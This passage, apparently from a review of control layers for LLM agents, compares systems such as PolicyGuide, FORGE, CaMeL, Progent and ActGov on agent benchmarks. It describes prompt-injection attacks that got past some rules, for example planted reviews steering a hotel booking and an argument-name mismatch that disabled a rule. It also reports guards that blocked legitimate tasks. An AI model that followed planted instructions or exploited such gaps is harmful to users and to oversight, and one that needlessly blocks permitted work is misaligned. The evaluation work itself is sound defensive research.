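Accuracy could not have risen, because it was already perfect. The rule was also easy to satisfy, because the rejection message contained the name of the approval tool and instructions to keep calling it until it succeeded. The test is therefore good evidence that agents can follow instructions after a block and continue their work, but it doesn't cover rules that require an agent to give up its plan, or approvals that a human supervisor might refuse.

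### Guiding the whole procedure

Gates on database changes can't correct mistakes that happen before the agent proposes a change, and such mistakes are common in telecom support. PolicyGuide, built by Kang and colleagues, tracks the procedure from the start. It turns each domain's policy into a graph of required steps; the telecom graph has 127 nodes. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a second language model compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first unfinished step for each open request and gives the agent instructions for its next action. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph between messages.

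In one airline example, a customer asks for a particular flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent tries to book it at once. PolicyGuide first directs the agent to ask for the customer's ID and retrieve the customer's profile. It then takes the agent through the flight search, payment, baggage and insurance, and authorises the booking only after the customer has confirmed a summary.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguided ReAct agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier checker. PolicyGuard also uses a language model that reads the conversation, but it acts only when the agent proposes a database change. The agent and both checkers used GPT 5.4.

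| Domain | ReAct pass^4 | PolicyGuard pass^4 | PolicyGuide pass^4 | PolicyGuide's gain over ReAct, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 16.0 points (2.0 to 30.0) |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 1.8 points (−7.0 to 10.5) |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 42.1 points (31.6 to 52.6) |

In telecom, PolicyGuard raised task success by about 1 point and PolicyGuide raised it by 42. Of the 71 telecom tasks that require the agent to act, the agent passed 3 in all four runs without guidance and 39 in all four runs with PolicyGuide. In retail, where the policy rarely prescribes the order of steps, PolicyGuide's gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

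In a further test on 40 telecom tasks, the second model ran on the same schedule but read the plain policy instead of the graph. Pass^4 was 35.0%, compared with 67.5% for the full system and 25.0% for ReAct, so the extra model calls explain only part of the gain. Kang and colleagues also removed the second model and put the graph in the agent's own prompt, which gave a pass^4 of 32.5% on the telecom tasks. On 40 retail tasks, the same change reduced pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%. A written procedure can evidently lower task success if nothing outside the agent tracks its progress.

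The airline graph, which GPT 5.4 had written, also worked with other models. It raised pass^4 from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, no more than PolicyGuard did, and from 48% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

PolicyGuide also improved procedure, but many successful runs still contained procedural errors. On the 40 telecom tasks, successful runs rose from 79 to 142 of 160, and successful runs with every procedural step correct rose from 28 to 90. The other 52 successful runs broke the procedure somewhere. Ten of the 18 failures happened because the second model sent the customer to a human when a permitted repair was still available. These results support explicit procedures with outside tracking, but they do not show that strict enforcement would work as well, because a language model judges the steps and the block on unauthorised changes is only temporary.

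### How far the gains carry over

In the airline domain, following the policy is part of the score, so a layer that makes the agent refuse correctly raises success almost by definition. PolicyGuard's result with GPT 5.4 is the clearest case. The agent passed 18 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four runs without PolicyGuard, and all 24 with it. This gain has practical value because refusing correctly is part of a customer-service agent's job. But PolicyGuard did not improve how well the agent carried out permitted requests. The agent passed five of the 26 tasks that require action both with and without it, while PolicyGuide raised that number to nine.

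Hong and colleagues ran one experiment in which compliance mattered less to the score. They had language models write a policy for MedAgentBench, a set of 300 medical-records tasks that give the agent no reason to break a rule. Checks on 23 of the policy's requirements raised GPT-5's success from 59% to 67%. However, GPT-5 scored 64% with the benchmark's original, more general tools, which is not significantly different from 67%. The checked tools also required extra arguments, which may have changed how the agent worked. The experiment suggests that rules needn't lower success in such a setting, but it gives little reason to expect them to raise it.

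The rules may also fit the test tasks too well. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy but evaluated them on the same 50 tasks they had used to choose the suite. Hong and colleagues checked their rules against the benchmark's data before measuring the effect. PolicyGuard notes that the published airline policy for PCAS, an earlier version of FORGE, used hand-tuned word lists to recognise what customers meant. Real customers might use other words. A better test would freeze the rules and run them on new requests. The cancellation gate would probably do well, because it copies a short rule and made 161 correct blocks without an error. The baggage gate would probably do badly, since it failed even on the tasks its authors knew.

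The wording of a rejection may account for part of the gain. A message that an economy ticket is not eligible for cancellation gives the agent the relevant rule when it needs it. After reading their traces, Hong and colleagues suggest that this feedback is why success rose. *PolicyGuard* offers some indirect evidence. On airline tasks that require action, its specific advice added 3.8 turns to the average GPT 5.4 conversation, while ToolGuard, a set of code checks with fixed error messages, added 5.8. But ToolGuard also blocked 74% of proposed changes, compared with 44% for PolicyGuard, so the messages are not the only difference.

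If most of the gain comes from the reminder, a better prompt might achieve the same without a gate. Reddy and colleagues did not test this, but they argue that a prompt could not help with the deceptive customer because the model is wrong about the facts, not the rule. That seems too strong, since an instruction to trust only the booking record might prevent the mistake. PolicyGuard tested something close to a reminder by making GPT 5.4 review each of its own proposed changes, using the same policy and checklist as the separate checker. The agent's airline pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with the separate checker, so for this model at least, the reminder achieved only a third of the gain.

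Researchers could measure the effect of the message directly by keeping the same gates and replacing each explanation with the single word "rejected". Reddy and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. A company that installs a gate gets both the block and the message, so the result would matter less for deciding whether to use a gate than for deciding how carefully to word its messages.

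## When do rules lower task success, and what do they cost in time and money?

FORGE raised success on the airline tasks but lowered it on AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions. AgentDojo gives the agent no policy to break, so when nobody is attacking, rules prevent few mistakes but can still block many useful actions.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares four versions of a GPT-4o agent on this benchmark. All four repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a defence built into AgentDojo. One had no other protection. Another had a tool filter, in which a language model reads the request and removes tools the task seems not to need. The other two ran under FORGE, one with provenance rules and one with the information-flow rules of FIDES. Each version had 485 ordinary runs and 4,745 runs under attack.

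| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The provenance rules let the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks as the information-flow rules, and the two rule sets were about equally safe. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even if FORGE stops them. Without those cases, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time under the provenance rules and 0.3% under the information-flow rules. In all the remaining successful attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final reply, which FORGE did not check.

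### One hotel booking under two sets of rules

In one of AgentDojo's travel tasks, the user says a friend recommended a hotel, Le Marais Boutique. The agent should look up its reviews and rating and, if the rating is above 4, book a room from 11 to 15 January. The reviews are untrusted because an attacker could have written one.

Under the information-flow rules, reading the reviews makes the agent's whole context untrusted. The monitor then rejects the booking because it is a consequential call, even though the user asked for it and named the hotel.

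For the booking, the provenance rules check that the user asked for a reservation and that the hotel's name comes from the user or from a record the operator maintains. Both are true, so the booking can go ahead. If a planted review contained an instruction to email a stranger, the rules would block the email because neither the request nor the address came from a trusted source.

The rules don't check why the agent decides to book a hotel, so a fake review could still change that decision. In three attacked runs without the repeated prompt, planted text got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and the attacker's choice was in the trusted catalogue.

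Other requests don't name their target. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the rules find the largest file in the folder listing and compare it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a new listing would show the next-largest file as the largest, and the agent might delete that too. FORGE therefore rejects a deletion if any listing in the agent's context shows a different file as the largest. This prevents the second deletion, but it could also block a legitimate one if the folder changes between two listings.

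The provenance rules still lower task completion by 21 points. For example, they block a bill payment if the account number appears only in an untrusted file, even though the user may want to make that payment.

### Why the same system helps on one benchmark and hurts on another

Whether blocking a call raises or lowers success depends on what would have happened without the block. On the airline tasks, most runs with a forbidden call would have failed anyway. On AgentDojo, the unprotected agent completes most ordinary tasks, so most of the calls FORGE blocks there would probably have helped.

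The agent also has less chance to recover after a blocked call. With the provenance rules, FORGE blocked at least one call in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed its task in 36 of those 151 (24%). With the information-flow rules, it blocked at least one call in 287 runs, and the agent completed its task in 10 of them (3%). The rate was about three-quarters on the airline tasks, where the agent could often succeed by refusing the customer, but an agent can't complete a task such as paying a bill by refusing.

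These counts account for nearly all of the loss. Suppose that the runs with blocks would otherwise have succeeded at the average rate of 83.7%. Multiplying their share of all runs by the change in their success rate gives:

provenance rules: 151/485 × (23.8 − 83.7) = −18.6 points

information-flow rules: 287/485 × (3.5 − 83.7) = −47.5 points

The measured losses were 21.2 and 50.5 points.

A rule that lowers completion of ordinary tasks can raise it under attack, because planted text may otherwise distract the agent from the user's task. Without the repeated prompt, the tool filter raised completion under attack from 56.9% to 63.5% but lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 79.0% to 72.4%. Both changes are 6.6 points, so the filter would raise overall completion only if more than half of all runs contained an attack. Few companies are likely to face that many attacks, so for most of them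 the reason to use a filter is the harm it prevents.

### What the full FIDES system costs

The 33.2% in FORGE's comparison understates what FIDES can do. FORGE applied the FIDES rules to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which reads every tool result directly, whereas FIDES hides untrusted text behind variable names. FIDES's designers tested the variables and the rules separately, using GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The averages below weight the four environments equally and cover runs without attacks.

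| Version | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES with the rules switched off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with rules | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the rules on, GPT-4o and o1 both did better in FIDES than as ordinary agents, so hiding untrusted text in variables recovers some of the tasks lost to the rules. But even with the rules off, the variables lowered GPT-4o's score by 24 points, partly because it confused variable names and did not consistently use the second model that reads hidden text. They lowered o1's score by only 6 points.

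Turning on the rules then lowered GPT-4o's task success by another 11 points and o1's by another 17. The stronger model, o1, did much better with the awkward interface but lost more under the rules, possibly because it could complete more of the tasks they forbid.

### Tasks that depend on outside instructions

A control layer can look better than it is if the test tasks rarely require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. The FIDES paper, which uses a different criterion, counts about 20.

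Li and colleagues built their own benchmark of 60 tasks in online shopping, software repositories and daily errands. Each task requires the agent to find and follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, so an agent that ignores every instruction in outside text will fail. For example, a shop might not complete an order until the agent enters a one-time password that the shop has just emailed to the user.

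Li and colleagues tested the tool filter, CaMeL and two systems that are more flexible, Progent and DRIFT. Progent has a language model write a set of permitted tool calls for each task and update it as the task proceeds. DRIFT starts from a plan but has a validator that can accept departures from it. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed when there was no attack. One task equals 1.7 percentage points.

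| Agent model | No defence | Tool filter | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 28.3% |

The tool filter usually failed because it removed a tool that the user's request didn't seem to need, such as email in a shopping task. CaMeL writes its program before it receives any outside instruction, and it completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Progent had trouble assigning permissions among many tools, and its errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful.

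The loss in task success was no smaller with newer models. Progent lowered task success by 47 points with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and its loss rose from 47 points with the older Claude model to 55 with the newer one. DRIFT's loss rose from 23 to 60 points between the two OpenAI models and from 27 to 43 between the two Claude models.

The measured benefit shrank at the same time, because newer models resist the benchmark's standard attack better on their own. Without a defence, that attack succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o, 5.0% against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. DRIFT reduced the rate for Claude to 0.2% but lowered task completion by 43 points, which looks like a poor trade on this attack alone. Li and colleagues think newer models have seen the standard attack in training, so it probably understates the danger. Attacks they tailored to the tasks succeeded in 3.0%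 of cases against the same Claude model.

The test may also exaggerate how much the rules lower task success. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped and waited. A real user could approve an unexpected step, such as fetching a password from her email.

### ActGov and the problem of unfamiliar tasks

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to leave the agent free to change its plan. Before each tool call, it fills in a fixed set of fields, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Code fills in some fields and a language model fills in others. Fixed rules then determine whether the call may run. GPT-5.5 proposed these rules over ten rounds of revision, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and recorded failures, and people reviewed the rules.

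The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark and agent model | No defence | ActGov | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 71.4% | 65.3% | 34.7% | 18.4% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 22.4% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 67.4% | 30.6% |
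| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

ActGov kept most of the agent's ability on AgentDyn and held the attack success rate to at most 0.7%. On AgentDojo it stopped every attack but lowered task completion by 4 to 14 points. Here too, the loss was not smaller for stronger models. GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest model, lost the least on AgentDojo, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, which did best without a defence, lost the most on AgentDyn.

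The AgentDyn result may be partly due to testing the rules on tasks that had helped to shape them. Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs of user tasks and attacks into a development half and a test half. But the scores for ordinary tasks are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the test used all 60 tasks, including any used in development.

In their own transfer test, the agent completed far fewer tasks under rules developed on a different benchmark. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, completion on AgentDyn was 60.0% under rules developed on AgentDyn and 10.0% under rules developed on AgentDojo. Completion on AgentDojo was 75.5% under its own rules and 22.4% under the AgentDyn rules. No attack succeeded in either transfer test, because the rules blocked most of what they didn't cover. A company that adds new tools could see a similar drop until it revises its rules.

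A system can also perform much worse in other teams' tests than in its designers' own. *Progent* (2025) reports that its system cut successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo while maintaining task completion. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the system lowered task completion by 6 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues' adapted version completed only 18% to 31%.

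Missing documentation may be one reason for CaMeL's low scores. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's result by looking at it, but CaMeL has to write the code that reads the result before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output to perform reasonably well, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one. Adding these descriptions would probably raise CaMeL's scores on AgentDojo, but would help less on AgentDyn, where its program also lacks steps that nobody could have predicted from the user's request.

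### Time and money

The checks take almost no time. With 32 agents running at once on airline tasks, FORGE's median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's program, while an average conversation took more than a minute. Blocks cause longer delays because the agent has to read the rejection, call the model again and try something else.

| Test | Mean time per run, without and with rules | Mean API cost per run, without and with rules |
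|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 67.1 s → 70.7 s | 25.7 → 26.6 cents |
| τ²-bench retail | 63.8 s → 63.6 s | 25.6 → 26.1 cents |
| Drug safety | 59.4 s → 67.3 s | 5.9 → 7.1 cents |
| AgentDojo, provenance rules | 5.9 s → 7.7 s | not recorded |
| AgentDojo, information-flow rules | 5.9 s → 10.2 s | not recorded |

The τ²-bench figures are averages over three models and stay within the limits given in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which are increases of under 7% in time and under 4% in cost. Single models can exceed those limits; with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the airline tasks, time rose by 8% and cost by 5%. Because more airline runs succeeded with the rules, the average cost per successful run fell slightly, from 34.4 to 32.6 cents.

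In the drug-safety test, where every block sent an agent back to obtain approval, time rose by 13% and cost by 20%.

On AgentDojo, the provenance rules raised the mean run time by 30% but the median by about 6%, so most runs took about as long as before and a minority took much longer. Nine in ten of the test runs were under attack, so a company that rarely faces attacks should see fewer blocks and shorter delays.

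Failed tasks add to the time needed per completed task. Dividing the mean time by the share of all runs that completed the user's task gives about 8 seconds without rules, 12 with the provenance rules and 30 with the information-flow rules. A company would also have to pay someone to do the tasks the agent could not complete.

Layers that consult a language model take more time and money. FIDES's second model adds turns to the conversation, and Progent calls a model to write and update permissions. Progent may also take up a person's time, because about 6% of its updates would widen the agent's permissions and so need approval. In the main tests, an automatic setting gave that approval. When a person instead reviewed the initial permissions and every widening, no attacks succeeded.

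### Does a fixed output format harm reasoning?

Some control layers require the model to write in a fixed format, such as JSON with certain fields, so that code can check its output. This might make the model's answers worse even if the layer never blocks anything. Tam, Wu and colleagues (*Let Me Speak Freely?*, 2024) found that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks such as school mathematics, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. A fixed format sometimes helped on classification tasks.

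Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. In one test, GPT-3.5 always put the answer before the reasoning when it wrote in JSON, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. dottxt, which makes software for constrained output, also objected that the prompts differed between the two conditions. In *Say What You Mean* (2024), it reran the reasoning tasks on a small Llama 3 model with better-matched prompts and got slightly higher scores with the fixed format than without it.

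Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue in *CRANE* that a format that allows only the final answer prevents the model from working through the problem, which would explain both results. When they let the model reason freely and applied the format only to the parts that a program had to read, accuracy on tests of symbolic reasoning was up to 10 points higher than with either fully constrained or unconstrained output.

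A gate on tool calls usually adds no such restriction, because an agent's tool calls already have a fixed structure. The risk is greater in a design like Kim's, where the model must put its whole proposal into a structured record. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the model reason in prose before it fills in the record.

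## Who writes the rules, and how is their correctness checked?

A control layer enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate, for example, enforced a mistaken rule. The value of a control layer therefore depends on how well someone translated the written policy into code, which is harder than it looks even for a short rule.

### From a sentence to a formula

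The airline's cancellation rule gives four grounds: a booking in the last 24 hours (D), a flight the airline cancelled (A), business class (B) or insurance that covers the reason (I). Translated literally, the first condition becomes

D → permitted,

where the arrow means "if … then". For the customer with the ten-day-old ticket, D is false, and the formula then holds whether or not the cancellation is permitted. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, found this error in a translation of the airline's policy by a commercial Amazon tool. Their checker gives the formulas and the facts of the case to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, and it allows the call if such values exist. Nothing in the translation ruled out "permitted", so the checker allowed cancellations after the 24 hours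 had passed.

A clerk who reads "you may cancel if" understands "and not otherwise", but a formula has to include that part explicitly. The obvious repair, permitted → D, is too strict, because it forbids cancelling a business-class ticket after the first day. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use that form in a simplified example. A correct version needs all the exceptions in one formula, along with the ban on cancelling once the customer has flown any part of the trip (F):

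permitted → not F and (D or A or B or I).

Each letter also needs a source of data. For F, He and colleagues require every cancellation c to have a matching check c′ in the trace:

c′ ≺ c, c′.reservation = c.reservation, and c′.result = "no flights flown",

where ≺ means "came before". The second condition stops an agent from checking one reservation and then cancelling another.

Suppose the booking time is missing. In the design by Winston and colleagues, the variable D has no fixed value, so Z3 can set it to true and the call goes through. In the design by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS* and in FORGE, the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. "Block unless the booking is recent" stops the call, but "block if the booking is old" lets it through. A test on complete records would not reveal the difference.

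Some policy sentences have no single correct translation into formal rules. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes the database, but one "yes" might cover a single change or everything the agent has just proposed. For an agent without a control layer, Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of changes broke the policy if every change needs its own confirmation, and 36.8% did if one confirmation can cover a batch. No formal method can determine which reading is correct, so the airline has to decide which one it meant.

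### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. One of their rules amounts to this:

```
when:   the agent is about to transfer money
if:     the recipient is not a verified family member
then:   ask the user to inspect the transfer
```

Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. The rule is easy to read because a separate function handles the difficult part, which is determining who counts as family.

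Another rule lets a household robot pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule covered 96 of the test's 250 hazardous scenarios. However, somebody has to maintain the list, because the robot cannot water a plant that is missing from it. With a full set of hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

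### Rules translated from prose by a model

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the airline's policy. Asking a language model for the formulas produced syntax errors and undefined names. Returning the errors to the model fixed the syntax, but the translation still lacked many essential conditions. Amazon's tool produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that these covered 95% of the policy, but this was the version that contained the 24-hour error.

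The final version needed custom instructions and manual repairs, some of them based on mistakes found by running the benchmark. Even then, 29% of the agent's database changes were invalid, down from about half without the checker. This may be because GPT-4o extracts the facts of each case from the conversation, so Z3 may apply the rules correctly to wrong values.

In FORGE, a model also translates prose into Datalog, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* warns that the translation carries no formal guarantee. The paper describes two checks, one for requirements that have no rule and one for rules that no requirement supports. The 24-hour rule could pass both because it corresponds to a real sentence in the policy.

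To measure the defects in more detail, Yu and colleagues had an open model with 26 billion parameters translate each policy five times, then compared every candidate rule with the available tools and their arguments. The table counts repeats of the same defect separately.

| Defect | Airline, 79 candidates | Retail, 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
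| Rule demands confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Rule reads an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rule applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model wrote this as a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool, and would have blocked every call.

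Comparing rules with a list of tools cannot catch a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. The telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay can only test a rule if the recordings include the action it covers, and one of the airline rules covered a tool that no successful run had used.

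### Rules generated from examples

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot from ten short guidelines and 25 example scenarios. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean almost all blocks were justified but the rules missed 29% of hazards. Elsewhere they describe 95.56% as the share of hazards caught, which contradicts the recall figure.

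The kinds of error are clearer than how often they occur. Given a vague guideline about unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring. Its rule about heating objects on a stove did not cover a kettle full of wine. For a programming agent, its rules caught 87.26% of risky code, and some of the code they missed involved sensitive files not named in the examples. For a self-driving car, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, and one rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

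Zhang and colleagues use examples in both directions when they generate ActGov's rules. Ordinary tasks expose rules that are too strict, and successful attacks expose gaps. After each revision, Z3 searches for a case r and a verdict v that the rules P would produce but a safety requirement A forbids:

there exist r and v such that P(r, v) and not A(r, v).

If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If none exists, the requirement holds for every case that ActGov's fixed fields can describe. That is stronger evidence than any number of passed tests, but it covers only requirements that somebody wrote down beforehand. It also doesn't show that the rules allow useful work. ActGov's rules blocked most ordinary tasks on a benchmark they were not developed for.

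In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a checker, and then a proof in Lean that the checker matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the policy, so any misreading of the policy in the specification will also be in the checker.

Comparing two sets of rules can also miss an error that both share. The airline rules that Yu and colleagues compiled would have refused 228 recorded calls, and a hand-written reference set refused all 228. Some of these refusals were wrong because both sets blocked one tool for every basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changing the flights on these tickets but lets the customer upgrade the cabin on the same flights, and the tool makes both kinds of change.

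### Have language models removed the cost of writing rules?

Language models make rules very cheap to draft. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy into rules with 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with the commercial model. The compiled rules were about as useful as hand-written ones. A small agent completed 39.2% of the airline tasks without rules, 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules, 46.4% with the commercial model's rules and 47.6% with the open model's. The test used only 50 tasks, so it could have missed moderate differences between the rule sets.

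People still had to define the conditions that the model uses to write rules. Yu and colleagues defined 34 for the three customer-service domains, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and each needed code to evaluate it and a list of the tools that can change it. The model can only connect these conditions to tools, so a clause that matches none of the conditions gets no rule. The compiled retail rules missed 40 violations, 21 of which involved two clauses that the rules did not cover, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written reference set had also missed such cases until an audit found them.

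Review also still takes a lot of work. After a model has drafted the formulas, He and colleagues go through the policy clause by clause and add any missing formulas by hand. The reviewer has to understand both the policy and the formal language, and a fluent draft that is 95% complete may be harder to check than an obviously broken one. Language models have therefore removed much of the work of drafting, but a company still has to define terms, settle ambiguities and find errors.

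### Trained guards

A company could avoid translating its written policy by training a second model, a guard, to judge each proposed call against it. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, in *AgentPolicyForge*. They filled in policy templates, such as a limit of $500 per transfer, and generated requests that would lead an agent to respect or break the resulting rules. An agent that had not seen the policy proposed calls, which they ran in simulated environments to help label them. Over ten rounds, an attacking model produced new requests using strategies that had worked before, and they trained the guard on the results, including its own mistakes.

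The table compares the trained guard with an agent that has the policy in its prompt. In each cell, the first figure is for scenarios similar to those used in training and the second for less familiar ones.

| Protection | Attacks in which a violation ran | Permitted requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Guard before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
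| Guard after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

Compared with the policy prompt, the trained guard reduced successful attacks by 44% and 40% (5 to 7 percentage points) and rejected fewer permitted requests, although it rejected more of them than it did before training. The comparison is uneven because the guard judged calls from an agent that had not been given the policy. An agent with both protections might do better than one with either alone.

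Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that a program could classify from the encoded policy and the recorded data. The guard still errs on about one attack in twelve, even though code can express all the rules involved. They recommend using complete executable checks directly where these exist, and intend the guard for policies that nobody has encoded. Their test doesn't measure how well the guard handles policies that need judgment, for which a company would have most reason to use it.

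A model used as a guard also makes mistakes that a simple program would not. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of database changes, and in four cases it rejected a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour window. When a smaller local model checked every change, the agent's pass^5 was 16%, compared with 32% under the compiled rules.

Correcting a trained guard is harder than correcting a rule. A developer who finds the basic economy error can edit one line and know which verdicts will change. To correct a guard, the developer has to add examples and retrain it, which may change verdicts on unrelated calls. Guards are also harder to audit. An auditor can check a rule's conditions one at a time, but a guard's written explanation may not be what caused its verdict.

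### Policies that code cannot decide

Rules work badly when a policy depends on someone's intent. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that forbids any change the user did not request. Their code treats a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or had paid them before. In 11 of 140 attacks on a Llama agent, the agent followed planted instructions to pay people the user had paid before, and the rule allowed it. For other changes, the code looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay". In a travel task, it rejected a legitimate request to "add" a calendar event because "add" was not on the list.

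Fairness is also difficult, because code can't decide which differences between customers matter unless somebody has already listed them. A rule can give every customer with a three-hour delay the same compensation, but a policy of treating customers fairly may require an exception for someone who missed a funeral. Free text, such as the customer's reason for cancelling, raises both problems.

One option is to have a person review what the rules flag. In a test of a programming agent, Wang and colleagues' rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected these themselves and let 58 run, about one in six, because the code was harmless. A rule that blocked automatically would have stopped all 58. The trained guard could also be used with human review, because it can flag a call for verification instead of blocking it. It marked about 97% of violating calls for verification or blocking,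 along with 5% to 9% of compliant ones. How well human review works depends on whether the reviewer has the time and information to notice a problem.

A classifier can also supply one fact to an explicit rule. For the airline, a model could label the customer's reason as covered or not covered by insurance, and code would combine the label with the booking record. Zhang and colleagues use a model this way in ActGov, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* allows classifiers inside Datalog rules. The rest of the rule stays exact, so a wrong label can't let a customer cancel a trip she has partly flown.

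The classifier can still assign the wrong label. If it can only add a reason to block an action, its mistakes stop some of the company's useful work, but if its label can permit an action, an attacker has a reason to write text that produces that label.

### Conflicts, defaults and upkeep

FORGE resolves conflicts between rules in favor of denial, but this may leave the agent unable to proceed. Yu and colleagues built two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Both rules passed their checks, which examine one rule at a time. Analysis of a whole policy can find direct contradictions and redundant rules, but *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that this analysis is not always complete when rules refer to themselves.

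The operator has to choose a default for calls that no rule covers. Allowing them suits a policy that lists a few dangerous actions, and denying them suits one that lists what each agent may do. The choice matters most when somebody adds a tool. If the default is to allow, the new tool runs without restrictions until somebody writes a rule for it. If the default is to deny, it doesn't run until a rule permits it. A company could use different defaults for lookups and for changes to its records.

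Rules can also fail without any visible error. In one test by Yu and colleagues, a rule against unknown recipients never blocked anything because it checked an argument called "recipient", while the email tool's argument was called "recipients". In the office environment, five of the six links between rules and tools had such a mismatch, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with the rules and 7.3% without any. A software update that renames an argument could disable a working rule in the same way, so a company should repeat its checks whenever a tool or the policy changes.

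Repairing a rule can also have side effects. The Slack rules had a similar mismatch that let 15 of 105 attacks run, and fixing it stopped all of them. But the repaired rule was broader, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

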